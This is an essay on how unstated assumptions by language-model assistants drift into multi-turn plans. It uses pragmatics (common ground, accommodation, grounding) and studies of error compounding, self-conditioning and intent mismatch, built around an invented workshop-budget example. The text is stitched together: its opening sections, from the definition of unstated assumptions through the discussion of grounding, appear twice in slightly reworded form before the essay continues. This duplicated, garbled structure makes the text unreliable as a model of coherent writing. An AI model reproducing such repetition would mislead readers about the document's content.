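# Unstated assumptions in multi-turn planning with language models: why agreement can drift away from what the user meant

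## What an unstated assumption is and how it comes to look agreed

People who plan a trip, a budget or a piece of software with an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude rarely begin with a full specification. They describe what they want in a sentence or two and work out the rest over many turns. The language model behind the assistant has to fill in whatever the request leaves open before it can give a usable answer. An unstated assumption is a choice the model makes in filling these gaps that it doesn't mention but that its answer depends on.

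Most of these choices do no harm, and an assistant that asked about all of them would be tedious to use. A wrong choice causes trouble when it goes unnoticed and later answers build on it. The user may then have agreed to every part of a plan that rests on something they never meant. Philosophers of language and psychologists worked out how this happens between people decades before chat assistants existed, and most of their account also applies to conversations with assistants.

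### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a staff workshop "under 20,000". The assistant replies with a budget of 8,000 for a venue, 5,000 for catering and 4,000 for a facilitator. It leaves out travel without saying so. The user writes "sounds good". Over the next few turns, the assistant recommends a venue at 8,000, drafts an agreement with a facilitator at 4,000, and calls the remaining 3,000 a reserve. Then the user mentions that 15 of the staff work remotely and will cost 300 each to bring in.

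| Item | Budget the user approved | Budget with remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Catering | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Facilitator | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Travel, 15 people at 300 | no line | 4,500 |
| Total | 17,000 | 21,500 |
| Against the limit of 20,000 | 3,000 under | 1,500 over |

If travel had come up at the start, the assistant could have set aside 4,500 of the 20,000 for it, planned everything else around the remaining 15,500, and looked for a cheaper venue.

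### Three conditions

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines implicit assumptions for the case where a model writes code from a request in ordinary English. An assumption is implicit if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code. Two programs are meaningfully different if they behave differently on at least one input that the request doesn't rule out.

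Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical answer has fewer than a dozen lines but makes at least five choices that the request doesn't mention. It hashes passwords with MD5, a weak method, and issues session tokens with no expiry. It raises a bare error after three failed attempts, keeps its sessions in memory instead of a database, and searches its records one at a time. The code runs. Wu calls the resulting kind of defect "working-but-wrong", meaning that the program passes its tests but doesn't do what the developer wanted. Very short tasks have the same problem. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and an empty list if no pair exists.

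The definition applies quite well to plans. The request for a workshop doesn't mention travel, the budget allows nothing for it, and a budget that included travel could also have come in under 20,000 with a different venue. The plan is also working-but-wrong in Wu's sense, since 17,000 passes the only check the user stated. The test, however, doesn't carry over to plans. A programmer can run two programs on the same input and compare the results, but nobody can hold the same workshop under two different plans. Whether another plan would differ meaningfully depends on the user's situation and priorities, and the request often includes neither.

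These conditions don't require the model to have thought about travel. The second concerns only how the output behaves, so a model can "assume" something in this sense without weighing the alternatives. For an assumption to be unstated, it must also be absent from the text of the conversation. The exclusion of travel meets this condition, but the 8,000 for the venue does not, because although it was also a guess, the assistant wrote it down and the user could have objected to it.

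Wu's test catches many assumptions that hardly anyone would care about. For example, a budget that assumes sandwiches when the user might have wanted a hot lunch would meet all three conditions. An assumption is a harmless default if the user would make the same decisions under every alternative that fits their real situation. Otherwise, it changes the plan. The same assumption can be either, depending on the situation. With nine remote staff, travel would have cost 2,700 and the total would have been 19,700, so the budget would have been inaccurate but the bookings would have been fine. With a tenth traveller, the total would have been exactly 20,000, which is no longer under the limit. The assistant didn't know how many people worked remotely, so it couldn't tell which kind of assumption it was making. Rare assumptions can also be serious. Only 3% of the 180 programming tasks in Wu's benchmark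 involved an assumption about security, but a single bad one can invalidate a whole system.

Users also take things for granted. The workshop user presumably thought of 20,000 as the price of the whole event, including fares, and didn't say so because it seemed obvious. The model's assumption about the same open choice contradicted the user's. A careful reader can find traces of the model's assumption in its output, but the user's stays hidden until a later remark reveals it, and Wu's definition doesn't cover it. Some users' assumptions are plainly false and need correcting, as when someone plans around a train that no longer runs. The workshop user wasn't wrong about anything, but the request was underspecified, meaning that several meaningfully different budgets would have satisfied it.

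### Common ground and accommodation

Two people can have the same information without being able to rely on it together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she instead writes to them jointly, the visit becomes common ground.

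Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which is weaker than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, perhaps only for the length of a conversation. A proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. One of Stalnaker's examples shows why requiring belief would be too strong. At a party, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows that the glass contains mineral water, but he also knows whom she means, so he doesn't correct her. For the rest of their conversation, it is common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

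Each speaker has only a belief about what the common ground is, and that belief can be false. Stalnaker calls a conversation's context "defective" when the parties take different things for granted, and he points out that they may all fail to notice. The workshop conversation has a defective context from the first budget onwards.

Stalnaker's definition is about minds, so it may not apply to a language model. The psychologist Herbert Clark, who did much to develop the theory, briefly discusses artificial agents in his encyclopedia article *Common Ground* (2025). He says people talk to them on the pretense that they are real agents of a nonstandard type, and try to establish common ground that fits the pretense. For planning, it's probably enough to say that the assistant "accepts" a proposition if its later answers treat the matter as settled.

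An assumption can enter a plan without anyone proposing it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game, in which a running score determines what counts as correct play. If a batter walks to first base after three balls instead of four, the score doesn't change to make him right, but in conversation it tends to change to make what was said acceptable. When someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, that presupposition comes into place at that moment, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation.

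In his last example, two people are planning to steal plutonium, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." They may not have mentioned a car before. The remark makes sense only if the plan includes a car, so the plan now includes one unless the other person objects, for example by suggesting mopeds instead.

A budget can work in the same way. A total of 17,000 for a workshop is acceptable only if the lines above it cover what the workshop costs, and a user who raises no objection lets that assumption stand. But Lewis's plotter says the words "getaway car", so the partner knows what to object to, whereas the budget doesn't mention that travel is excluded. The user accommodates the general assumption that the list is complete, without noticing what is missing. On Stalnaker's definition, the exclusion therefore never becomes common ground, because the user doesn't accept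 it. It still becomes part of the plan because the later answers build on it.

Stalnaker also explains when accommodation is reasonable, and the workshop example doesn't meet his conditions. In his standard case, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob had never heard of a sister, but he accepts that she exists because Alice surely knows whether she has one. In the workshop example, the user knows where the staff live and the assistant doesn't, so the user has no such reason to accept the assistant's assumption. Stalnaker adds a case from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter reveals her engagement by mentioning in passing that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. Her father may not dispute the engagement, but he would certainly want to comment on it, so it shouldn't be introduced as background. A user would probably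 also want to comment on an assumption that turns out to be worth more than a fifth of the budget.

### What "sounds good" is evidence of

On Lewis's rule, silence is enough. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue from recordings of casual British conversation that people do more work than that. Speaker and listener carry on until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This work is grounding. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. Clark and Schaefer distinguish five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

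1. continued attention;
2. starting on the relevant next contribution, such as answering the question;
3. acknowledgement, such as a nod or "yeah";
4. demonstration, for instance by a paraphrase;
5. display, which means repeating the words verbatim.

"Sounds good" is an acknowledgement, which is in the middle of the list. How much evidence people need depends on the stakes and on how complicated the message is. In one recording, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the other speaker repeats it, and the first confirms it before they move on.

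Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people who assumed all was well unless they noticed signs of trouble would often accept information with little justification. They also explain why people still stop checking early. People try to keep their joint effort low, and the standard of understanding they aim for depends on their purpose. Gossip, for example, needs less checking than a call to directory enquiries. This seems to me the awkward part for planning with an assistant.

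## What an unstated assumption is and how it comes to look agreed

People who plan something with a conversational assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually ask for a trip, a budget or a piece of software in a sentence or two, then work out the rest over many turns. The language model behind the assistant, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, has to fill in whatever the request leaves open before it can give a usable answer. When it does this without saying so, it makes an unstated assumption, which is a choice that the request left open, that the answer depends on, and that nobody stated.

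Most of these choices do no harm, and an assistant that asked about all of them would be very tiresome to use. But if a wrong choice goes unnoticed and later answers build on it, the user may agree to every part of a plan that rests on something they never meant. Philosophers of language and psychologists explained how this happens between people decades before chat assistants existed, and most of their account also applies to conversations with assistants.

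### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a staff workshop "under 20,000". The assistant replies with a budget of 8,000 for a venue, 5,000 for catering and 4,000 for a facilitator, leaving out travel without saying so. The user writes "sounds good". Over the next few turns, the assistant recommends a venue at 8,000, drafts an agreement with a facilitator at 4,000, and refers to the remaining 3,000 as a reserve. Then the user mentions that 15 of the staff work remotely and that bringing in each of them will cost 300.

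| Item | Budget the user approved | Budget with remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Catering | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Facilitator | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Travel, 15 people at 300 | no line | 4,500 |
| Total | 17,000 | 21,500 |
| Against the limit of 20,000 | 3,000 under | 1,500 over |

If travel had come up at the start, the assistant could have subtracted its 4,500 from the 20,000, leaving 15,500 for everything else, and looked for a cheaper venue.

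### Three conditions

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines implicit assumptions for the case where a model writes code from a request in ordinary English. An assumption is implicit if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but lead to meaningfully different code. Two programs are meaningfully different if they behave differently on at least one input that the request doesn't rule out.

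Wu's main example is a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical answer is working code of fewer than a dozen lines that contains at least five choices the request doesn't mention. It scrambles passwords with MD5, a weak method, issues session tokens that never expire, raises a bare error after three failed attempts, keeps sessions in memory instead of a database, and searches its records one at a time. Wu calls the resulting kind of defect "working-but-wrong", meaning that the program passes its tests but violates what the developer wanted. Very short tasks have the same problem. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and an empty list if no pair exists.

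The definition applies quite well to plans. The request for a workshop doesn't mention travel, the budget includes nothing for it, and a budget with a travel line could also have come in under 20,000, with a different venue. The plan is even working-but-wrong in Wu's sense, since 17,000 passes the only check the user stated. The test doesn't carry over, because it requires running two programs on the same input and comparing the results, and nobody can run the same workshop under two different plans. Whether another plan would differ meaningfully depends on facts about the user's situation and on what the user cares about, and the request often contains neither.

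These conditions don't require the model to have thought about travel. The second concerns only how the output behaves, so a model can "assume" something in this sense without weighing the alternatives. In a conversation, "unstated" adds the condition that the assumption was never written down. The assistant also guessed the 8,000 for the venue, but the user could have objected to that figure because it was written down, while the exclusion of travel was not.

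Wu's three conditions cover many assumptions that hardly anyone would care about, such as a budget that assumes sandwiches when the user might have wanted a hot lunch. An assumption is a harmless default if every alternative that fits the user's real situation would leave the user's decisions unchanged. Other assumptions change the plan, and the same assumption can be either kind. With nine remote staff, travel would have cost 2,700 and the total would have come to 19,700, so the budget would have been inaccurate but the bookings would have been fine. A tenth traveller brings the total to exactly 20,000, which is no longer under the limit. The assistant didn't know how many people worked remotely, so it couldn't tell which kind of assumption it was making. Rare assumptions aren't necessarily harmless either. Only 3% of the 180 programming tasks in Wu's benchmark involved an assumption about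 security, yet a single bad one can invalidate a whole system.

Users take things for granted as well. The workshop user presumably thought of 20,000 as the price of the whole event, fares included, and didn't say so because it seemed obvious. That contradicted the model's assumption about the same open choice. A careful reader can find the model's assumption in the output, but the user's doesn't show until a later remark reveals it. Wu's definition doesn't cover the user's assumption. Some users' assumptions are false, as when someone plans around a train that no longer runs, and those need correcting. The workshop user wasn't wrong about anything, but the request was underspecified, meaning that several meaningfully different budgets would have satisfied it.

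### Common ground and accommodation

Two people can have the same information without either being able to assume that the other has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know about the visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she instead sends one email to them both, the visit becomes common ground.

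*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which is broader than belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, perhaps only for the length of a conversation. A proposition is common ground in a group if all members accept it, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. One of Stalnaker's examples shows why requiring belief would be too strict. At a party, Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini". Bob knows that the glass contains mineral water, but he knows whom she means and doesn't correct her. For the purposes of their conversation, both accept that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

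Each speaker has only a belief about what the common ground is, and that belief can be false. Stalnaker calls a context "defective" when the parties to a conversation take different things for granted, and he points out that they may all fail to notice. The workshop conversation is defective in this sense from the first budget onwards.

Stalnaker's definition is about minds, so it may not apply to a language model. According to Clark (2025) in *Common Ground*, people talk to artificial agents on the pretense that these are real agents of a nonstandard type, and they try to establish common ground that fits the pretense. For planning, it is probably enough to say that the assistant "accepts" a proposition if it treats the matter as settled in its later answers.

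An assumption can get into a plan without anyone proposing it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game, in which a running score determines what counts as correct play. If a batter walks to first base after three balls instead of four, he has broken the rules, and the score doesn't change to make him right. The score of a conversation does tend to change in this way, which Lewis calls accommodation. If someone says something that requires a presupposition that isn't yet in place, the presupposition comes into place at that moment, within certain limits and provided nobody objects.

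His last example is about planning. Two people are plotting to steal plutonium, and one says, "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate." Perhaps neither has mentioned a car before. The remark makes sense only if the plan includes a car, so the plan now includes one unless the other plotter resists, for example by suggesting mopeds.

A budget can work in the same way. A total of 17,000 for a workshop is acceptable only if the lines above it cover what the workshop costs, and a user who raises no objection goes along with that assumption. But Lewis's plotter says the words "getaway car", so the partner knows what to object to, whereas the budget never mentions that travel is excluded. The user accommodates only the general assumption that the list is complete, without noticing what is missing from it. On Stalnaker's definition, the exclusion therefore never becomes common ground,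 because the user doesn't accept it, but it still becomes part of the plan because the later answers build on it.

Stalnaker also explains when accommodation is reasonable, and the workshop doesn't fit his explanation well. In his standard case, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob had never heard of a sister, but he believes Alice at once because she surely knows whether she has one. In the workshop this is reversed, because the user knows where the staff live and the assistant doesn't. Stalnaker adds a case from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter reveals her engagement by mentioning in passing that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. Her father may not dispute the engagement, but he would certainly want to comment on it, so it may be wrong to introduce it as background. The workshop assumption seems closer to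 this case than to Alice's, since it turns out to be worth more than a fifth of the budget.

### What "sounds good" is evidence of

On Lewis's rule, silence is enough. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue from recordings of casual British conversation that people do more work than that. Speaker and listener carry on until both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". This work is grounding. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it. Clark and Schaefer distinguish five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

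1. continued attention;
2. starting on the relevant next contribution, such as answering the question;
3. acknowledgement, such as a nod or "yeah";
4. demonstration, for instance by a paraphrase;
5. display, which means repeating the words verbatim.

"Sounds good" is an acknowledgement, which is in the middle of the list. How much evidence people need depends on their purpose and how complicated the message is. In one of the recordings, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the other speaker repeats it, and the first confirms it before they move on.

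Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people who assumed all was well unless they saw signs of trouble would often accept information with little justification. They also explain that people still stop checking early because they try to keep their joint effort low, and because the standard they aim for depends on their purpose. Gossip, for example, needs less checking than a call to directory enquiries. This is awkward for planning, where the purpose can change halfway. While the user is collecting ideas, "sounds good" may be enough confirmation for a rough budget. Once the user is about to book a venue, that is no longer enough, but the earlier approval still stands, and nothing in the chat marks the rise in stakes.

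A user can also understand a budget without accepting what it depends on. Clark and Schaefer rank the kinds of evidence that someone has understood, and verbatim repetition is the strongest on their list. The workshop user understood the budget and could have repeated every figure in it, but that would not have revealed that travel was missing. A loose paraphrase in the user's own words is better for catching omissions. If the user had written "great, so 17,000 gets everyone there and fed", the mismatch would have been obvious.

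The approval is weak evidence that the user accepts leaving travel out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a user who is happy to leave it out would answer "sounds good" 90% of the time, and a user who hasn't noticed would do so 80% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the answer raises the probability that the user accepts the exclusion from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. A reply like "fine, people can pay their own fares" would make acceptance almost certain, because someone who hadn't noticed would almost never write it.

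Clark and Schaefer's model describes people talking to each other, and typed chat has no nods or eye contact. The computer scientist Traum considered the model as a design for collaborative software and found that its main ideas applied directly but its details were poorly suited to implementation. Their ranking is more useful for judging conversations with assistants than for describing how the assistants work.

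### Whether the mismatch corrects itself

Stalnaker was once fairly unconcerned about defective contexts. He argued in 1978, in a passage Peet quotes in *Defective Contexts*, that they are unstable. Listeners interpret what they hear in light of their own presuppositions, so a hidden difference in presuppositions is likely to cause a failure of communication. Everyone has a motive to prevent that, and conversation provides plenty of clues that a difference exists. Some differences may survive, but they are harmless if they don't affect anything that comes up.

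Peet disagrees and thinks ordinary conversation often continues despite differences in understanding that nobody notices. In a case he takes from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a patient believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh. Someone tells her that they have no pain apart from the arthritis in their lower limbs. She accepts this, but the speaker has ruled out a painful thigh and she hasn't. In planning, both sides can likewise use the phrase "the cost of the workshop" without difficulty while ruling out different things. Peet also observes that people let things pass that they don't accept because they have aims besides communicating, such as avoiding conflict. His cases and arguments can't establish how often such misunderstandings occur. Measuring that for assistants requires logs of real use.

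The workshop example partly supports both of them. The mismatch surfaces when the user mentions the remote staff, which is the sort of clue Stalnaker had in mind. But for several turns before that, the mismatch was harmless by his standard because travel hadn't come up, and during those turns the plan gained a venue and a facilitator. His argument gives us reason to expect a correction at some point, but much less reason to expect one before the plan depends on the mistake.

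### The transcript

Language models make this worse because they generally work partly from their own earlier replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the transcript so far, including those replies, and the model writes the next reply from that rather than remembering the conversation as a person would. Some products shorten or summarise long transcripts, and some add notes from earlier chats.

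The model then reads its own guesses as input. The transcript shows who wrote each message, but it doesn't mark which figures the user insisted on and which the model filled in to complete a table. The user's "sounds good" comes directly after the 17,000, so the figure looks approved. The exclusion of travel is even harder to recover because no sentence records it. To notice it, the model would have to check what the budget leaves out. It can do this, because earlier text influences the next reply without determining it, but nothing in the transcript prompts it to.

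In the workshop conversation, the assistant introduced the assumption in its first reply. It built on that assumption when it recommended the venue, drafted the facilitator's agreement, and described the 3,000 as a reserve, treating money needed for fares as spare. There were at least four chances to catch it. Before the first reply, the assistant could have asked whether the 20,000 had to cover travel. In the reply, it could have written "this excludes travel", which would have given the user something to object to, as the plotter had with the car. At the approval, either side could have restated what the total was supposed to pay for. Before recommending a venue, the assistant could have checked the budget against everything the user expected to spend. Each would have taken a sentence or two. After the remark about the remote staff, the user has to find more than 1,500 in savings among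 items that both sides had treated as settled.

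## Theory: why errors compound across the steps of a plan

A single wrong assumption broke the workshop budget, and most plans depend on several. The workshop also needs a date, a head count, a length for the day and a decision about whether prices include tax. If a plan depends on k independent assumptions, each right with probability p, the probability that all of them are right is p^k. For 12 assumptions at 95% each, that is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so an assistant would get at least one assumption wrong in about 46% of such plans.

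If someone has a chance r of catching each wrong assumption before it does damage, each assumption ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)r. If r is 0.5, the 95% becomes 97.5%, and all 12 are right with probability 0.74.

By the same formula, a plan's chance of being entirely right drops to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) assumptions. At 95% accuracy per assumption, the chance drops to 50% between 13 and 14 assumptions. At 97.5%, it does so at about 27, so catching half the errors roughly doubles the length of plan an assistant can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this result for the steps of a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They warn that it assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, with no self-correction. They use it only to build intuition, and the numbers here are also illustrations, not measurements.

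### What the formula leaves out

Assumptions in a plan are rarely independent. If all 12 follow from one belief about the event, such as that everyone works in the same building, they are right or wrong together, and the whole plan is right 95% of the time. If no plan ever contains more than one error, the figure falls to 1 − 12 × 0.05, or 40%. The average number of wrong assumptions per plan is 0.6 in both cases, but in the first case each plan has either none or all twelve wrong.

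Dependence also affects the chance of catching an error. The workshop conversation offered at least four chances to notice the missing fares. If each chance had caught a wrong assumption half the time, independently of the others, only one wrong assumption in 16 would have survived all four, and 12 assumptions would all have ended up right about 96% of the time. But the budget had no line for travel at any of those points, so whatever hid the omission at the first probably hid it at the others too.

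*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat better model, in which an error can persist without immediately causing failure. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error into a clean run and a 5% chance of turning a contaminated run into a failed one. With no recovery, only about 10% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing the contamination, about 60% have. These rates are invented too, but they show how much the outcome depends on whether errors can be reversed after they enter.

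The formula also gives every assumption the same weight. If nine of the 12 are harmless defaults, only three can damage the plan, and the probability that all three are right is 0.86, compared with 0.54 for all 12. But the assistant has to know which three they are.

Finally, p^k does not account for when someone catches an error. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this timing matters by giving agents tasks that lacked a key detail and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. For cases where the missing detail was the goal, meaning what the agent was supposed to produce, the table shows the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

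| When the agent learned the goal | Tool-use tasks (MCP-Atlas) | Office tasks (TheAgentCompany) | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

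In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal no longer helped the agent by 70% of the way through. The office tasks were so hard that timing made no visible difference. In software repair, learning the goal late was still much better than never learning it. The software repair result contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no clarification at all. The sharp decline in benefit comes from only 18 pairings of a model with a task, so its exact shape is weak evidence. Wasted work did rise with delay in all three sets of tasks.

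Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment. If a fraction C of the work so far depends on the missing detail and nobody can undo that work, a correction can recover at most 1 − C of the value it would have had at the start. In the workshop example, suppose the user has signed contracts for the venue and the facilitator. Those contracts commit 12,000 of the 20,000 budget, and the fares take another 4,500. This leaves 3,500 for catering, but the plan had allowed 5,000.

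### Whether errors make further errors likelier

An early mistake can spoil later answers in two ways. Later answers may carry the mistake forward, as the venue recommendation did with the missing fares, even if the model makes no new mistake. Or mistakes in the transcript may make the model more likely to make new ones. In that case, p falls as the conversation goes on, and p^k overestimates the chance that every step is right.

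Sinha and colleagues tested for the second effect with a simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

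The researchers then rewrote the models' past answers and varied how many of them were wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters coped well with a long, correct history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

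The effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out intermediate reasoning first, did equally well at turn 100 whether the history was right or entirely wrong. Many assistants now work this way, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in them. But the arithmetic task favours reasoning, because the model can look up the number again in the dictionary. In the workshop example, the assistant could not have learned where the staff live by rereading the transcript.

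*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, distinguished work within a step from a counter that the model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the conversation hurt the counter far more than the work within a step. A budget total carried from one reply to the next is a similar counter.

Studies of agents on realistic tasks also find that errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. In general computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of this clustering must be due to task difficulty, since hard tasks produce strings of wrong steps whether or not one causes the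 next.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) addresses that objection by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. When an agent made a tool call that was unusual among successful runs, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. This is better evidence that one step affects the next, but it doesn't separate new errors from inherited ones, because a single bad decision can lead to several unusual calls in a row.

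Recovery depends heavily on feedback. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software-engineering agents that had made a mistake still solved the task 72% of the time, often because a failing test exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19% of the tasks, which the researchers attributed to poorer feedback. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. This suggests that unstated assumptions will be hard to catch, since no test fails when a budget leaves out fares and only the user can point out the omission.

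Agents may not use contrary evidence even when it is available. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs. The first error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents in successful runs noticed and used such evidence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the typical result as output that is self-consistent but wrong, because each step reuses earlier output as if it were correct. The workshop budget was similarly wrong even though all its figures agreed with one another.

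There is some evidence that an earlier mistake doesn't always make an agent perform worse, and that a corrected one may even help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had already recovered from one error and then made another. They recovered from the later error without help in 56.8% of cases. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the first and 47.5% when it was of a different type. This difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to recover from.

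None of these studies tested whether one wrong guess about a user's wishes makes the next guess worse. Inheritance alone can explain the workshop case, without any change in p.

### Missing information and the average user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the trouble earlier, in working out what the user wants. They split performance into two parts. Write C for the conversation so far, I for a possible intent and R for a response. Then

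P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum runs over all the intents the user might have. The first factor is execution, or how well the model does a task once it knows what the task is. The second is inference, or how well it identifies the task from the conversation. They argue that execution stays fairly stable over a conversation while inference suffers, because people talking over many turns leave things out.

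When a user omits a constraint, several intents fit the same words, and even a very capable model can't tell from those words which one the user has in mind. The model then falls back on what is most common in its training data, which Liu and colleagues call the "average user". Suppose seven in ten people who ask for a workshop budget mean it to exclude travel. An assistant that knows nothing else does best by always leaving travel out, and it is wrong for three users in ten. A larger model might estimate that proportion more precisely, but it would still be wrong for the same three, which is why Liu and colleagues claim that scale alone can't solve the problem.

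This is a convincing account of the first reply in the workshop conversation. But the evidence for it comes from sharded conversations, tests in which a simulated user reveals a complete task at most one piece per turn. Models score far worse on these than when they get the whole task at once. The model may have had to guess at turn two, but by the last turn it has every piece in front of it, and its own earlier replies can't have removed anything from the user's messages. In information theory, extra context never increases an ideal reader's average uncertainty, so a limit on information can't explain why the final answer is wrong.

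*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced these tests, supports this. It also gave models all the pieces in a single message, and they kept 95.1% of their score on the original task. This result doesn't rule out that the simulated user loses a detail when it rephrases the pieces during the conversation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, largely close that gap. They took finished sharded conversations, left the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes. Some of these were probably luck, since models can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to prevent this. But on 40 selected conversations with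 one model, Qwen3-14B, regenerating the answer from the edited history worked much better than regenerating it from the original. This suggests that in many of the failures, the user's messages contained enough information to get the task right.

Most of the loss in sharded conversations remains even when the model's earlier replies are blanked out, so those replies are not the whole problem. In the same experiment, blanking them raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the loss from sharding averaged about 0.19 across the five models. The edit also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because earlier drafts contain useful work. *LEAD* (2026) reports a related problem on long puzzles, where running each step with no memory of the others made local errors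 impossible to undo. Models seem to have trouble assembling a task from scattered messages, whatever comes between them.

Self-conditioning doesn't supply the missing explanation either. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the arithmetic task, but the two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested still did about as badly as the other models.

Liu and colleagues later concede part of this, writing that the model "usually has access to the raw information" in these tests and that the difficulty is in telling how the user means to apply it. That may well be right, and their system for rewriting the user's request recovers about 20 points working from the same transcript plus some general rules. But this differs from arguing that the information is missing, in which case no model could find it. A better model might correctly interpret information that this one misreads, so the claim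 that scale can't help no longer follows.

They also support that claim with a number they appear to have misread. They say that performance in the original experiment degrades by a nearly constant 60% or so across models, and take this as a sign that all models share the same average user. In the original table, about 60% is the share of performance that models retain. For GPT-4.1, for example, dividing the sharded score by the full score on each of the six tasks and averaging the results gives 61.8%, the figure in the table's last column. The mistake is easy to make because the table's caption describes that column as performance drops, but the text gives the average loss as 39%. The loss is also not especially constant, ranging from about 34% to just under 50% across the 15 models, and even a constant loss could come from any weakness the models share.

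The part of the theory that still holds explains how a wrong assumption gets into a plan. It probably applies better to real planning than to the sharded conversations used in the tests, because those always supply the missing information eventually. A real user may never mention the remote staff, or may mention them only after paying for the venue.

### When a question is worth its cost

If information really is missing, the assistant can guess or ask. Let q be the chance that its guess is wrong, L the user's loss if it is wrong, and c the user's loss of time and attention from answering a question. The average loss is qL from guessing and c from asking, provided the answer settles the matter. The assistant should therefore ask when qL is greater than c.

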